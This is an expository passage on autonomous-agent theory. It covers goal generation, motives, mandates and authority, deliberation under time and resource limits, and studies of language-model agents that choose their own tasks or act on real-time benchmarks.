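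The example of greed producing the goal of robbing a bank seems to combine two steps. Most bank robbers would happily take the money without the robbery, so greed directly produces the goal of having the money, and the robbery is a derived goal. Greed is still distinct from the goals it produces, because a robber can achieve the goal of having the contents of a particular safe, but no sum would satisfy greed.

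Luck and d'Inverno build a hierarchy on this distinction. An object is anything with attributes and capabilities, an agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent with motivations. This makes agents very common. A table that supports somebody's computer counts as that person's agent, because we can ascribe to it the goal of holding the computer up. This broad definition suits their subject, which is how goals pass from one agent to another. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never begin, so it has to start with autonomous agents, which generate goals from their motivations.

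They specify how this happens. Each motivation is a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, in which m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed or variable. The agent also has a *goal base*, which is a store of goals that it knows about. A function, here called E, gives the effect on its motivations of satisfying any set of these goals, in light of the goals it has already adopted. The agent then adds the set gs with the greatest effect:

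goals′ = goals ∪ gs, where E(gs) ≥ E(os) for every set os of goals in the goal base.

Suppose a robot's hunger for electricity has a strength of 8 and its curiosity has a strength of 3. Its goal base contains recharging, worth 8, and exploring the attic, worth 3. The two together are worth only 6, because exploring would run the battery down again. The robot adopts the goal of recharging. Once the battery is full, its hunger falls to 0, exploring becomes the best option, and it heads for the attic. It does both without being told to. A similar rule makes it drop goals when doing so would best serve its motivations.

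This agent generates goals only by taking them from a store. If "visit the neighbours" isn't in the store, the robot can't form that goal, however lonely it is. This limit may matter less than it seems to, since most human goals are familiar ones too, but people presumably also build new goals from parts, as when a novelist decides to write about a lighthouse keeper's tax return. The specification also leaves open how the agent works out E, although a store of only twenty goals contains more than a million possible sets.

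In 1995, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished autonomy over means from autonomy over goals. A courier who may take any route but must deliver the parcel has autonomy over means. An agent with *goal autonomy* has goals that do not derive from anyone else's will, and it adopts other agents' goals only when it believes this will help it achieve its own.

An agent with goal autonomy can take orders. When a plumber mends a stranger's tap, the goal comes from the stranger, but the plumber adopts it as a means of getting paid, which he already wanted. An ordinary program runs whatever command it receives without weighing it against other aims.

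In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe draw on Castelfranchi's idea and treat the ability to generate goals as all or nothing. They mention that it might come in degrees but set that possibility aside. This leaves out a good deal, since a machine with one goal generator and a fixed store of goals is very different from a person whose interests keep changing.

### Motives without rewards

Luck and d'Inverno's agent adopts goals because they will serve its motivations. It scores every set of goals and picks the highest-scoring one, which makes it close to an agent that seeks reward. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, argues that an agent can acquire motives without any such calculation. In *architecture-based motivation*, a mechanism detects a certain kind of situation and produces a motive, much as a tap below the knee produces a kick. The agent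 then has a goal and may plan carefully to achieve it, but it need not expect any reward for doing so.

Such mechanisms could evolve because their benefits can come long afterwards. If kittens that pounce on leaves grow into cats that catch more mice, natural selection will favour whatever makes them pounce. As with thirst, the kitten need not know why. It may well enjoy pouncing, but Sloman argues that the enjoyment need not be what produced the motive.

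luccogzest extends the idea to ordinary human life. People suddenly remember an unanswered email, feel compelled to mend a broken object, or notice an inconsistency in an argument and can't leave it alone. He thinks many separate mechanisms produce these motives continuously, and that deliberation mostly works on the results.

An agent can also gain a top-level motive by forgetting why it adopted a subgoal. Luck and d'Inverno recall Sloman's earlier remark that this sometimes leads the agent to value the subgoal as an end. For example, someone who began saving for a house may still check the balance every night long after giving up on the house.

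Reward-based accounts explain motivation by what the agent gets or expects to get. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to maximise the total of a number called the reward. Curiosity might seem hard to explain this way, since a curious animal explores when there is nothing to eat. Researchers on *intrinsically motivated learning* deal with this by adding a reward that the program calculates for itself:

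r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the external reward, r_int is the internal reward, and β is the weight given to the internal reward. In one common version, r_int is the size of the program's error in predicting what will happen next, so the program learns to seek out situations it predicts poorly.

Rewarding an agent for surprise can work well, but randomness can distract the agent. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel to bring up random pictures. Agents rewarded for surprise then learned to get through the maze much more slowly, because random pictures stay surprising.

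Intrinsic motivation of this kind is still motivation by reward. The program looks behind a door because doing so brings an internal reward, while in Sloman's account a mechanism gives the agent the goal of finding out what is there. We could tell the two apart by switching off the internal reward. A program that was still learning should gradually stop looking behind doors, whereas an agent with Sloman's mechanism should continue.

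A defender of reward can always describe the kitten as getting a reward of 1 for each pounce, but as with utility functions, a description that fits the behaviour need not describe the mechanism that produces it. Sloman's argument shows that motives without expected reward are possible and that evolution could favour them. Experiments would have to determine how many human motives arise in this way.

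### The robot that stops vacuuming

luccogzest gives the example of a household robot that detects, while vacuuming, that its owner has collapsed. It generates the motive of summoning medical help. In a second version it detects an intruder and generates the motive of protecting its owner. He calls both of these new top-level motives, on the grounds that they are not subgoals of vacuuming. His essay is self-published, and he acknowledges that he produced some of the text with ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of his current view than of how to define the terms.

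Under the older definition, a top-level motive is not merely a means to another, so the example is incomplete. Calling for help is not a subgoal of vacuuming, but it may be a subgoal of something else. A manufacturer might well give a household robot the standing goal of keeping its owner safe, and calling an ambulance would then be a means to that goal, as moving the chair was a means to a clean carpet. The robot need not have acquired a new top-level motive when it stopped vacuuming, just as a man who leaves his accounts to collect his son from school has not acquired one.

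As with the nursemaid, whether a machine's goal is derived or top-level depends on whether the machine stores the overall aim. One robot might store the goal that its owner be safe and infer from it that he needs medical help, so getting help is a derived goal. Another might have no such stored goal, only a detector that directly triggers the goal of getting help when its owner collapses, so getting help is a top-level goal.

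Both robots call an ambulance, but they would behave differently in other situations. If the owner cancels the standing goal of keeping him safe and then collapses, the first robot should keep vacuuming. The second has no such goal to cancel, so it will still call for help. If the kitchen filled with gas, the first robot could work out that its owner was in danger and open a window, provided it knew what gas does. The second would do nothing unless it also had a generator for gas leaks.

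A standing duty to protect makes the case harder, because luccogzest distinguishes standards from goals. If the robot has only a standard that its owner ought not to come to harm, then the goal of calling for help is not a means to another goal, so it counts as top-level. But this could make the answer depend on what the programmer happened to call the duty. It seems better to look at how the robot uses the duty. If the robot represents its owner's safety as a state to maintain and uses this to work out what to do, the duty functions as a goal, and the goal of calling for help is derived from it.

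luccogzest writes that his robot generates the motive "asynchronously", meaning independently of whatever else it is doing. This fits the second robot, but it would also fit a first robot that kept a constant check on its owner's safety.

The second robot is also the less sophisticated of the two, since it is little more than a smoke alarm connected to a planner. So even a simple machine can have a top-level motive, and having more of them doesn't make it cleverer. luccogzest's full requirement is harder to meet, because the system must also give its motives insistence and intensity, reconcile them with its existing goals, standards and attitudes, and regulate them over time.

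### Who supplied the generators?

Either robot could have goals of its own even though a designer built the mechanisms that produce them. Evolution, parents and schools supplied the mechanisms behind human goals, so if a goal were an agent's own only when nothing outside the agent supplied its mechanism, people would have no goals of their own either.

Letting agents choose their own generators wouldn't help. An agent needs a motive to choose one generator over another, and that motive must come from a generator it already has. If the agent chose that generator too, it must have had an earlier one, and so on. Only an agent with no beginning could meet the standard, so the standard can't distinguish autonomous agents from others.

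It is more useful to ask how much the designer settled in advance. Someone who sets a timer to start the vacuum cleaner at nine has chosen both the particular goal and when to pursue it. The designer of the collapse detector chose neither, because the goal of getting help for this man on this floor tonight arose when a mechanism in the robot responded to a situation the designer never saw. Many cases fall in between, so a goal can be more or less the agent's own.

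The objector could point out that evolution had no purposes, whereas a designer chooses generators to suit a purpose. But parents also deliberately raise their children to be honest, and we don't usually conclude that a grown woman's honesty belongs to her mother, partly because the woman has had years to question and change it.

This suggests that it matters whether an agent's life can alter its generators. Luck and d'Inverno give their agents a fixed range of motivations, which they treat as innate. luccogzest thinks people are different, because their attachments to people, places and projects create new generators and modify old ones. Somebody who gets a dog begins to notice open gates and chocolate on low tables. He adds that an AI system that merely remembers a user is not attached to that user. To be attached, it would have to become "differently organized because of a relationship",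 so that it notices different things and treats different things as important.

Unlike evolution, a designer can also replace the generators later, which raises the question of who has authority over the agent.

### Origin or authority

Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a *mandate* over it, even if its goals originally came from outside. A mandate is an authorization that specifies what the agent may do on somebody's behalf, and that this person can revoke. An agent under a mandate is delegated, wherever its goals came from.

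Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, is mainly interested in personal assistants that act without waiting for a request. One of his examples is an assistant that picks up a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide whether any of these calls for action, and whether to interrupt, wait or stay silent. Such an assistant would form many goals nobody had requested, but Ferreira still classes it as delegated because it acts under a standing mandate from its user.

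The two ways of classifying agents cut across each other:

| | Somebody holds a mandate | Nobody holds a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Generates top-level motives | A nurse on shift | A stray cat |
| Has only a goal from outside | A coding agent working for a developer | A program that learns a game by playing against itself |

The bottom two examples are Ferreira's. He would call everything in the right-hand column autonomous, while Luck and d'Inverno would call everything in the top row autonomous. They agree that the cat is autonomous and the coding agent is not. They disagree about the nurse, who acts on the hospital's authority but has motives of her own, and about the game-playing program, which is under nobody's authority but can have no goal except winning.

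Ferreira's test is unsuitable for explaining how an agent works, because a machine can become autonomous under it without any change to its mechanisms. If a customer revokes a mandate on Monday night and the machine keeps running, it becomes autonomous on Tuesday, although a theory of its architecture would be the same on both days. But the test is the better one for deciding who is answerable for what the machine does. If the machine breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour will want to know who authorized it to be in the garden and has little reason to care which generator produced the goal of going there. Ferreira separates this authority from ownership, which is the power to keep the machine running or shut it down. When nobody holds a mandate, the owner is responsible.

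His paper reports no experiments, so the dispute is about which distinction deserves the word "autonomous". Engineers often use the word for a third thing, independence. Luck and colleagues describe a model by Barber and Martin in which an agent's autonomy is its share in making a decision, ranging from none if it takes no part to complete if it decides alone. Independence is useful to engineers because they can measure and adjust its degree. But an agent can depend on others to achieve a goal without getting the goal from them. For example, a cat needs someone to open a tin of sardines for it, but the wish for the sardines is its own.

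The origin of goals matters most to a theory of autonomous agency in Beaudoin's sense, because it is what a design for a mind has to explain.

### Machines that revise their goals

*Goal reasoning* is the study of agents that deliberate about their objectives and choose them for themselves. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes a model called *goal-driven autonomy*. A human operator gives the agent a goal, and the agent makes a plan along with expectations of what the world should be like after each action. It then monitors the plan in four steps. Suppose an unmanned underwater vehicle is surveying the seabed:

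1. *Discrepancy detection.* The vehicle compares what it observes with what it expected. It should have moved forty metres and has moved two.
2. *Explanation generation.* It looks for a likely cause, and hypothesizes that it is caught in a fishing net.
3. *Goal formulation.* It generates a new goal, to get free of the net.
4. *Goal management.* It adds this to its pending goals and selects which one to plan for next. It puts the survey aside and reverses.

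In a later model, the Goal Lifecycle, each goal passes through formulation, selection, planning, commitment and action. If something goes wrong, the agent can repair the plan or defer, revise or drop the goal.

Aha explains that letting an agent choose its own goals is worthwhile when designers can't list the right goal for every situation and an operator isn't always available to choose. If designers could write a complete list, as a function F: S → G from situations to goals, the agent could just look up its goal. Underwater vehicles meet both conditions because they can be out of contact for weeks, in waters where nets, mines and shifting currents create more situations than designers can list.

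These systems do more than follow a plan, but most of their new goals look like derived goals. If the vehicle is trying to escape from the net only to finish the survey, it should stop trying when the operator cancels the survey. If it would keep trying because it also has to bring itself home undamaged, escaping serves that standing goal. Escaping would be a top-level goal only if it had arisen directly from a mechanism that responds to being trapped. Goal-driven autonomy leaves this open, since the model doesn't specify how an agent should formulate goals. EISBot, a program that uses the model to choose which units to produce in a strategy game, also seems to have derived goals. However inventive its choices are, they presumably all serve the goal of winning.

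### Language models without a task

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model, carries out the actions the model proposes, and feeds back the results. A user normally supplies the task, but several recent experiments have left it out.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which an agent started work because its user had been away for more than thirty minutes. The user had given it no explicit task, and it chose its own from built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself. A policy allowed it to inspect things, write reports, create tools and carry out reversible maintenance, but not to publish, pay for or destroy anything. The routines and policy had already set the purpose of the work, so the tasks it chose are best understood as derived goals. The evidence is also limited to a single case reported by the system's own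 developers.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to propose its own task whenever the user didn't supply one. The agent could list, read and write files, and it kept one file as long-term memory between runs. They also encouraged it to be curious in the system prompt.

The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them badly. Over several runs without supervision, it decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for checking square numbers. These are standard exercises that are common in the text such models are trained on. The agent explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. If it failed to record that it had done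 a task, it was likely to set itself the same task again. When a user asked for more novelty, it adjusted in the next run, but it didn't store the request, and the effect didn't last long.

This agent kept a tendency to produce a certain kind of goal, but it kept particular goals only to the extent that it had written them down. A person who loses her diary, by contrast, may miss an appointment but will still want to finish her novel. Nachkov and colleagues report these observations without counts, and they tested a single small model that had probably never been trained to set tasks. They think training could improve all of this, so the results are weak evidence about larger or later models.

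Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six leading models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which became its input for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly, but it could not act on the outside world.

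Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, such as predicting its first action in the next cycle, which it got wrong. In the other seven, it philosophized about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Opus were philosophical, while Grok produced one run of each kind.

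One of the o3 runs comes closest to a lasting goal. The agent set out to build up a store of knowledge and chose to study ant colonies. It then thought of adding a "negative pheromone", a signal that repels, to a search method based on the trails that ants leave. Over the following cycles it worked out the mathematics, designed an experiment, wrote a program, and found four bugs by checking the code by hand. Nobody had asked for any of this, and each stage built on the one before.

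The experiment can't show that the goal was top-level, though. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the agent may have studied ants to follow an instruction to explore. That would make studying ants a derived goal. In one of the Gemini runs, the agent asked the operator about its purpose and learned that it should explore without guidance and generate its own goals. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and biases in their architecture. That alone would not disqualify the goals, for the same reason that a cat's goals aren't disqualified by having come from evolution.

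The consistency between runs is also hard to interpret. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings, we might expect three runs of one model to be similar. But Grok's three runs were all different at a temperature of 0, so low temperature can't fully explain the consistency.

No agent in the eighteen runs asked for more capabilities. The o3 agent had written a program it could not run. If it had cared whether its algorithm worked, it would have had an obvious reason to ask the operator for help, but it instead checked the program by imagining the results. This hints that it cared little about the goal, although ten cycles is a short time and o3 rarely sent messages in any of its runs.

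A stricter experiment would interrupt the project with an unrelated task, remove the notes about ants and the instruction to explore, and then see whether the agent went back to its algorithm. Szeider's agents had no competing task, and their notes were available at the start of every cycle.

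## Limited time and limited resources

Szeider's agents had no deadlines either, so the o3 agent lost nothing by spending its ten cycles on ants. An autonomous agent in Beaudoin's sense seldom has this freedom, because it faces three kinds of constraint at once, and easing one may not ease the others.

*Deadlines* come from the world. The last post goes at half past five, however clever the letter writer is. *Limits on processing* (memory, attention and computation) belong to the agent's mind. A chess player in a game without a clock has no deadline but still can't follow every line of play to the end. *Limits on physical means* concern energy, tools and the body. A lifeguard who sees swimmers in trouble at both ends of a beach may know at once how to save either, but she can swim to only one.

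We can identify which constraint is causing the trouble by asking what would help. The letter-writer needs a later mail collection, the chess player needs to be better at calculation, and the lifeguard needs a colleague. The limits on processing are also separate from one another. For example, a shopping list helps a shopper remember what to buy, but not work out whether they have enough money.

The constraints interact. Thinking takes time, so a deadline constrains a slow thinker more than a quick one. An agent can also use one resource to gain another. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, points out that available time limits an agent's rationality only in the short term, because the agent may be able to get more time, as a tenant does by asking the landlord for another week to decide. Doyle adds that the agent's constitution sets a lower limit on its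 rationality, which is how well it does without spending any time or attention. For example, a practised driver brakes for a child in the road before thinking.

### Fast, or in real time

*Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) cites two engineering definitions of "real-time", both different from the common use of the term to mean very fast. One requires a system to be "predictably fast enough for use by the process being serviced". The other requires it to respond within a strict time limit, whatever algorithm it uses.

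A slow system can therefore operate in real time when a fast one doesn't. Suppose an erratic controller usually responds in a tenth of a second but takes thirty seconds one time in a hundred, while a steady controller always takes two seconds. The erratic controller is about five times as fast on average, but if a valve must close within three seconds of an alarm, only the steady one always meets the deadline.

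The value of an answer depends on when it arrives. With terminal urgency, an answer loses all its value at the deadline, but arriving well before then may not make it more valuable. With gradual urgency, the value falls with every minute of delay. Ingrand and Georgeff also distinguish noticing an event from responding to it. A system might register a fire alarm within a tenth of a second and still take too long to choose an exit.

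### When to stop thinking

The simplest way to save thought is to accept the first option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Someone looking for a flat might decide to take the first one that is under £900 a month and within half an hour of work. She then doesn't have to compare every flat in the city, but her standard doesn't depend on the date. If she has found nothing suitable and her lease ends on Friday, she has to lower the standard or stay with a friend.

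An agent with a deadline also needs something to act on when time runs out. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy (1988) coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can give an answer whenever it is interrupted and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. A program planning a delivery round might begin with the addresses in the order they came in, then keep swapping pairs of stops whenever a swap shortens the route. The driver will still have a route to follow if they have to leave after ten seconds. Beaudoin and Sloman note that most AI planning methods of the time gave no solution until they had finished, whereas people can often produce a better or worse plan depending on how long they have. They add that an agent like this must be able to carry out incomplete plans, which means making some decisions along the way.

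Anytime algorithms let an agent divide its thinking time among several problems. *Deliberation scheduling* is deciding which problem to think about now, and for how long. It differs from deciding the order of activities, since an agent may need to think first about something it will do later. For example, a man who is cooking tonight and flying to India in June may have to think about his visa first, because the visa office closes at five.

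### Melting ice cream

Suppose an ice-cream seller's freezer fails on a hot afternoon. She has £160 worth of ice cream, and £10 worth melts every minute. She wants to find space for it in the freezers of nearby shops, and the longer she thinks, the better her plan. After *t* minutes of thought, her plan would save a fraction t/(t + 2) of whatever hasn't melted yet. Her assistant carries out each plan instantly, which keeps physical limits out of the example. The value saved is then

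(160 − 10t) × t/(t + 2).

| Minutes of thought | Still frozen | Share the plan saves | Value saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £150 | 33% | £50 |
| 2 | £140 | 50% | £70 |
| 3 | £130 | 60% | £78 |
| 4 | £120 | 67% | £80 |
| 5 | £110 | 71% | £79 |
| 8 | £80 | 80% | £64 |

She should stop after four minutes. Her plan would still be getting better after that, but more slowly than the ice cream was melting.

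Now give her a second motive. She wants to order her brother a birthday present from a shop that takes its last order in six minutes. A present chosen after *u* minutes of thought is worth 60 × u/(u + 2) pounds to her. (Putting both motives in pounds assumes the common scale that Beaudoin and Sloman doubt people have.) She can't think about both at once, so she deals with the ice cream first and gives the present whatever time remains:

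| Minutes on ice cream | Minutes on present | Ice cream | Present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | £70 | £40 | £110 |
| 3 | 3 | £78 | £36 | £114 |
| 4 | 2 | £80 | £30 | £110 |
| 5 | 1 | £79 | £20 | £99 |

She should now stop thinking about the ice cream after three minutes, although nothing about the ice cream has changed. A fourth minute would save another £2 worth of ice cream but reduce the value of the present by £6. She should also deal with the ice cream first. If she began with the present, she could achieve at most about £97, because the ice cream would melt while she chose, whereas the present loses no value until the shop stops taking orders.

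But working this out also takes time. If she spent a minute on it before starting, she could get at most about £102 from the rest of the afternoon. She would do better to follow a crude rule and deal with whatever is melting until the plan is not worth improving further. This gives four minutes to the ice cream and a total of £110. The calculation also assumes that she knows how quickly her plans improve. Dean and Boddy's scheduler relies on curves that show this, which a designer can estimate by running each procedure many times, but a person facing a new kind of problem usually has no such record.

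### Commitments that save thought

An agent can avoid scheduling every thought by treating some questions as settled. Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack (1988) argued that this is a large part of what plans are for. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday afternoon. Her plan gives her something definite to think about, such as how to get there and whether to bring boxes. It also saves her from weighing most of the other things she might do on Saturday.

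Their design does this with a *filter*, which checks whether a new option is compatible with the agent's existing plans. An invitation to a walk on Sunday passes, so the woman considers whether she wants to go. An invitation to a film on Saturday afternoon doesn't pass, so she turns it down without comparing it with moving boxes. The check has to be much cheaper than the deliberation it replaces, or it would save nothing. (This filter works on options for action, unlike the filter that decides whether a motive gets any attention.)

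A filter with no exceptions would be dangerous. If the woman's father goes into hospital on Saturday morning, visiting him conflicts with her plan, but she ought to consider it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack therefore add an *override*, which picks out certain kinds of option for deliberation even though they conflict with existing plans. The override only leads her to consider the visit, and she may still go to help her friend if she finds out that her father has only sprained a wrist.

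An agent with a sensitive override is *cautious* and often reconsiders its plans, while one with an insensitive override is *bold*. A bold agent will sometimes miss an option it would have preferred, but boldness can still be the better policy. Suppose that considering an incompatible option takes £2 worth of the woman's time, and that one such option in forty would leave her £50 better off. Considering all forty would cost £80 to gain £50. If the rare good option were worth £100, she should consider them all, unless she had a quick way to tell which ones were promising. The right degree of boldness also depends on how fast the world changes, which later experiments tested.

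*Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes a working system with a similar division. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) handled faults in the jets that control which way the space shuttle points. It stores ready-made plans and makes routine choices among them by fixed rules that take a strictly limited time. For example, once it has chosen a means to a goal, it doesn't reconsider unless that means fails, even if a better one turns up. *Metalevel plans*, which operate on the system's own beliefs, goals and intentions, can override these rules when a decision needs more thought.

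The metalevel plans themselves take time, so the system could need further plans for choosing among them, and so on. PRS ends this regress with a default. It looks for metalevel plans that apply to the current choice, then for any that apply to the choice among those, until it finds no more. It then picks at random from the last set it found, because an agent with no remaining reason to prefer one plan gains nothing by thinking longer. New events can interrupt a metalevel plan just as they can interrupt any other, so a long deliberation doesn't stop the system from noticing an alarm.

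### The best program for the machine

If even scheduling thought takes time and resources, what would it mean for an agent to use them as well as possible? Doyle describes an ideal agent that considers every possible action at each instant, works out how likely and desirable the consequences are, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No physical agent can do this, so falling short of it is hardly a design fault.

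Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. They ask which *program* would do best, given the machine it has to run on. A program *l* is *bounded optimal* for a machine M if no other program that M can run has a higher value of

V(Agent(l, M), E, U).

Here Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running program l on machine M, E is the environment or class of environments the agent will face, U is the measure of success, and V is the expected success of that behaviour. V already accounts for the program's computing time, because slow computation delays actions, which lowers V.

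Earning £114 is a poor standard for the ice-cream seller if she needs a minute of calculation to find the schedule that earns it. A program with "three minutes" written into it would earn £114 this afternoon but do badly on days when the ice cream melted faster. The bounded optimal program is the one that does best over the whole range of afternoons she will face, and it may be just a few rules of thumb.

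Bounded optimality defines precisely what it means to do well with limited resources, but it gives a designer no method for finding the best program, and the search may be extremely hard. The best program also changes with the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard for problems that can grow without limit. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. A designer can then look for such a program without starting again whenever the processor changes.

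### Would more hardware remove the limit?

Beaudoin and Sloman think an autonomous agent needs a good deal of parallelism, because it has to watch its surroundings while it acts, plans and evaluates what it sees. But they also say a person can't assess and plan for many motives at the same time. Human eyes process a whole scene at once, so it isn't obvious why management processes, which assess motives and make plans, should be more limited.

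The limit could be an accident of biology. But we can also construct an argument that any autonomous agent would have it:

1. An agent's plans draw on shared means, so they can conflict.
2. The agent can't find these conflicts by considering each plan alone, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of motives.
3. Separate deliberations use and change the same beliefs and intentions, so some of their steps have to take turns.
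4. The world doesn't wait for the results.
5. The agent can therefore deliberate fully about only a limited number of motives at once.

More hardware could ease the limit in premise 1, but it would have to include more bodies as well as more processors. A household with three robots can fetch medicine, answer the door and watch the stove at the same time. Even so, more bodies don't remove every conflict. In the robot nursemaid example, several nannies share one recharge point, and each extra nanny adds another battery to charge. Some motives also conflict no matter what resources the agent has, since no number of bodies would let a man both tell his sister a secret and keep it from her.

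Adding processors does little to offset the growth in premise 2. Ten motives form 45 pairs, and an agent could pursue them in 3,628,800 different orders. An eleventh motive multiplies the number of orders by eleven, so a planner that examined them all would need eleven times the computing power to finish in the same time. A sensible planner wouldn't examine them all, because some goals, such as watering the plants, have no bearing on most others, and rules of thumb can deal with many of the remaining interactions. Premise 2 therefore rules out exhaustive deliberation but still allows an agent to deliberate roughly about many motives.

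Premise 3 is about co-ordination. Suppose one process plans a trip to the dentist while another plans a trip to the tip, and both conclude that the car is free on Friday morning. One process could wait for the other to finish, or the agent could compare the two plans once both exist. Either way, some of the work must be done in sequence. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, says that if a fraction *s* of a job must be done in sequence, extra processors can never make the whole job more than 1/*s* times as fast. If a tenth of the agent's deliberation must be sequential, ten thousand processors will speed it up less than tenfold. *Faster* processors avoid this limit because they speed up the sequential part too.

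PRS has such a sequential step. On each pass, its interpreter adds at most one plan to the system's intentions, however many plans apply. Ingrand and Georgeff admit that this looks too restrictive, and they let metalevel plans add several intentions at once. They chose the restriction to keep the interpreter simple, so the design isn't evidence that every agent must have a sequential step.

The engineer's reply is strongest against premise 4. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would have plenty of time before most human deadlines. It might still have to wait to learn whether the bus was coming, but only because it lacked information, not processing power. Deadlines would become tight again if its rivals were equally fast, as happens when computers trade shares against one another.

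The argument still supports a limit relative to the demands on the agent. An agent with enough motives, in a fast enough world, will have to leave some of them unconsidered, and at some point it has to combine the results of separate deliberations. The argument doesn't establish that the limit must be nearly as tight as it is in people. Beaudoin and Sloman make the similarly modest claim that technology can reduce the limits on an agent's resources but can't remove them. They make it just after their example of a person who can't be in two places at once, the kind of limit for which the claim is easiest to accept.

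### Language models against the clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Meta, keeps time running while the model generates a response, whereas most tests of language-model agents pause it. It puts agents in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The main set has 800 scenarios, divided equally among five abilities. One of these, Time, is the ability to act at the right moment. For example, a user might ask the agent to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has answered within three minutes. A program checks every action that changes something in the phone, including whether the action came within the permitted window.

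GPT-5 did worse on Time the more it reasoned, although reasoning helped it greatly with Execution, the ability to carry out a long series of actions correctly:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then ran the Time scenarios again without counting the time the models took to answer. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. So GPT-5 could work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios but was always too late. It failed the other two-thirds even when its thinking time wasn't counted, so slowness wasn't its only problem. Letting models make several tool calls at once saved time but didn't raise their scores, although some scenarios require simultaneous actions that models can't fully express in the standard set-up, where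 they make one call at a time.

These models are now old. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists a best Time score of 8.5% but has no entries from after September 2025. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on all 800 scenarios, each with three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The best of the fifteen combinations scored 34.4% on Time, which by coincidence was also GPT-5's score when its thinking time was not counted. Jung and colleagues used different harnesses and grading from Meta's, so the rise from 8.5% is only a rough measure of progress. Their scores also depend on how quickly each company's servers responded.

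Jung and colleagues describe a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to email four people about a film night, book a cab for the first to reply, and put the event in the calendar once all four had answered. The replies came between 107 and 200 seconds after it told the user which day it had chosen. It booked the cab 17.5 seconds after the first reply and made the calendar entry 12.9 seconds after the last, which was quick enough to pass.

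Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested models on six types of game, including Snake and Tetris, that keep running while the model chooses a move. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which picks from a list of possible moves in about half a second. When the researchers paused the games during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

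Speed alone was not enough, however. Open-Jev-2B responded slightly faster than Jev but scored only 1.65, while the model with the highest average, 16.62, took 0.82 seconds to respond. Even a short delay can still be fatal. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left when that was safe, but its response took longer than one step of the game. By the time the snake turned, it had moved down a row, and the turn killed it.

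Pan and colleagues used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games instead of during them. It studied Jev's failures, tried out alternatives in paused games, and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. Such instructions let an agent benefit from deliberation that it has no time for when it must act.

Another approach is to run quick and slow thinking side by side. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced AgileThinker, which works this way, and reported that it beat agents using only one kind of thinking as the games became harder and faster. AgileThinker did much worse in a later comparison in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), but they built their version on a small model trained in games that paused until it acted.

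Schneider and colleagues instead trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in versions of Frogger and Snake that continued without an action if the model hadn't chosen one in time. They measured time by the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, the model produced between moves, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. They showed the model each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, and gradually shortened the time between moves during training.

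When the allowance was cut from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward. The model trained under time pressure lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on a new kind. Both models had the same number of tokens, so the difference came from how they had learned to use them. The model trained under time pressure also did better than a version trained to act without reasoning.

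## Changing, unpredictable and unfriendly environments

In an ordinary game of Frogger, the cars keep moving while the player thinks, but they move in straight lines at steady speeds, and none of them swerves to hit the frog. The world in Beaudoin and colleagues' definition is harder to live in. It has four properties that are easy to run together:

- It *changes* while the agent acts, through events the agent didn't cause.
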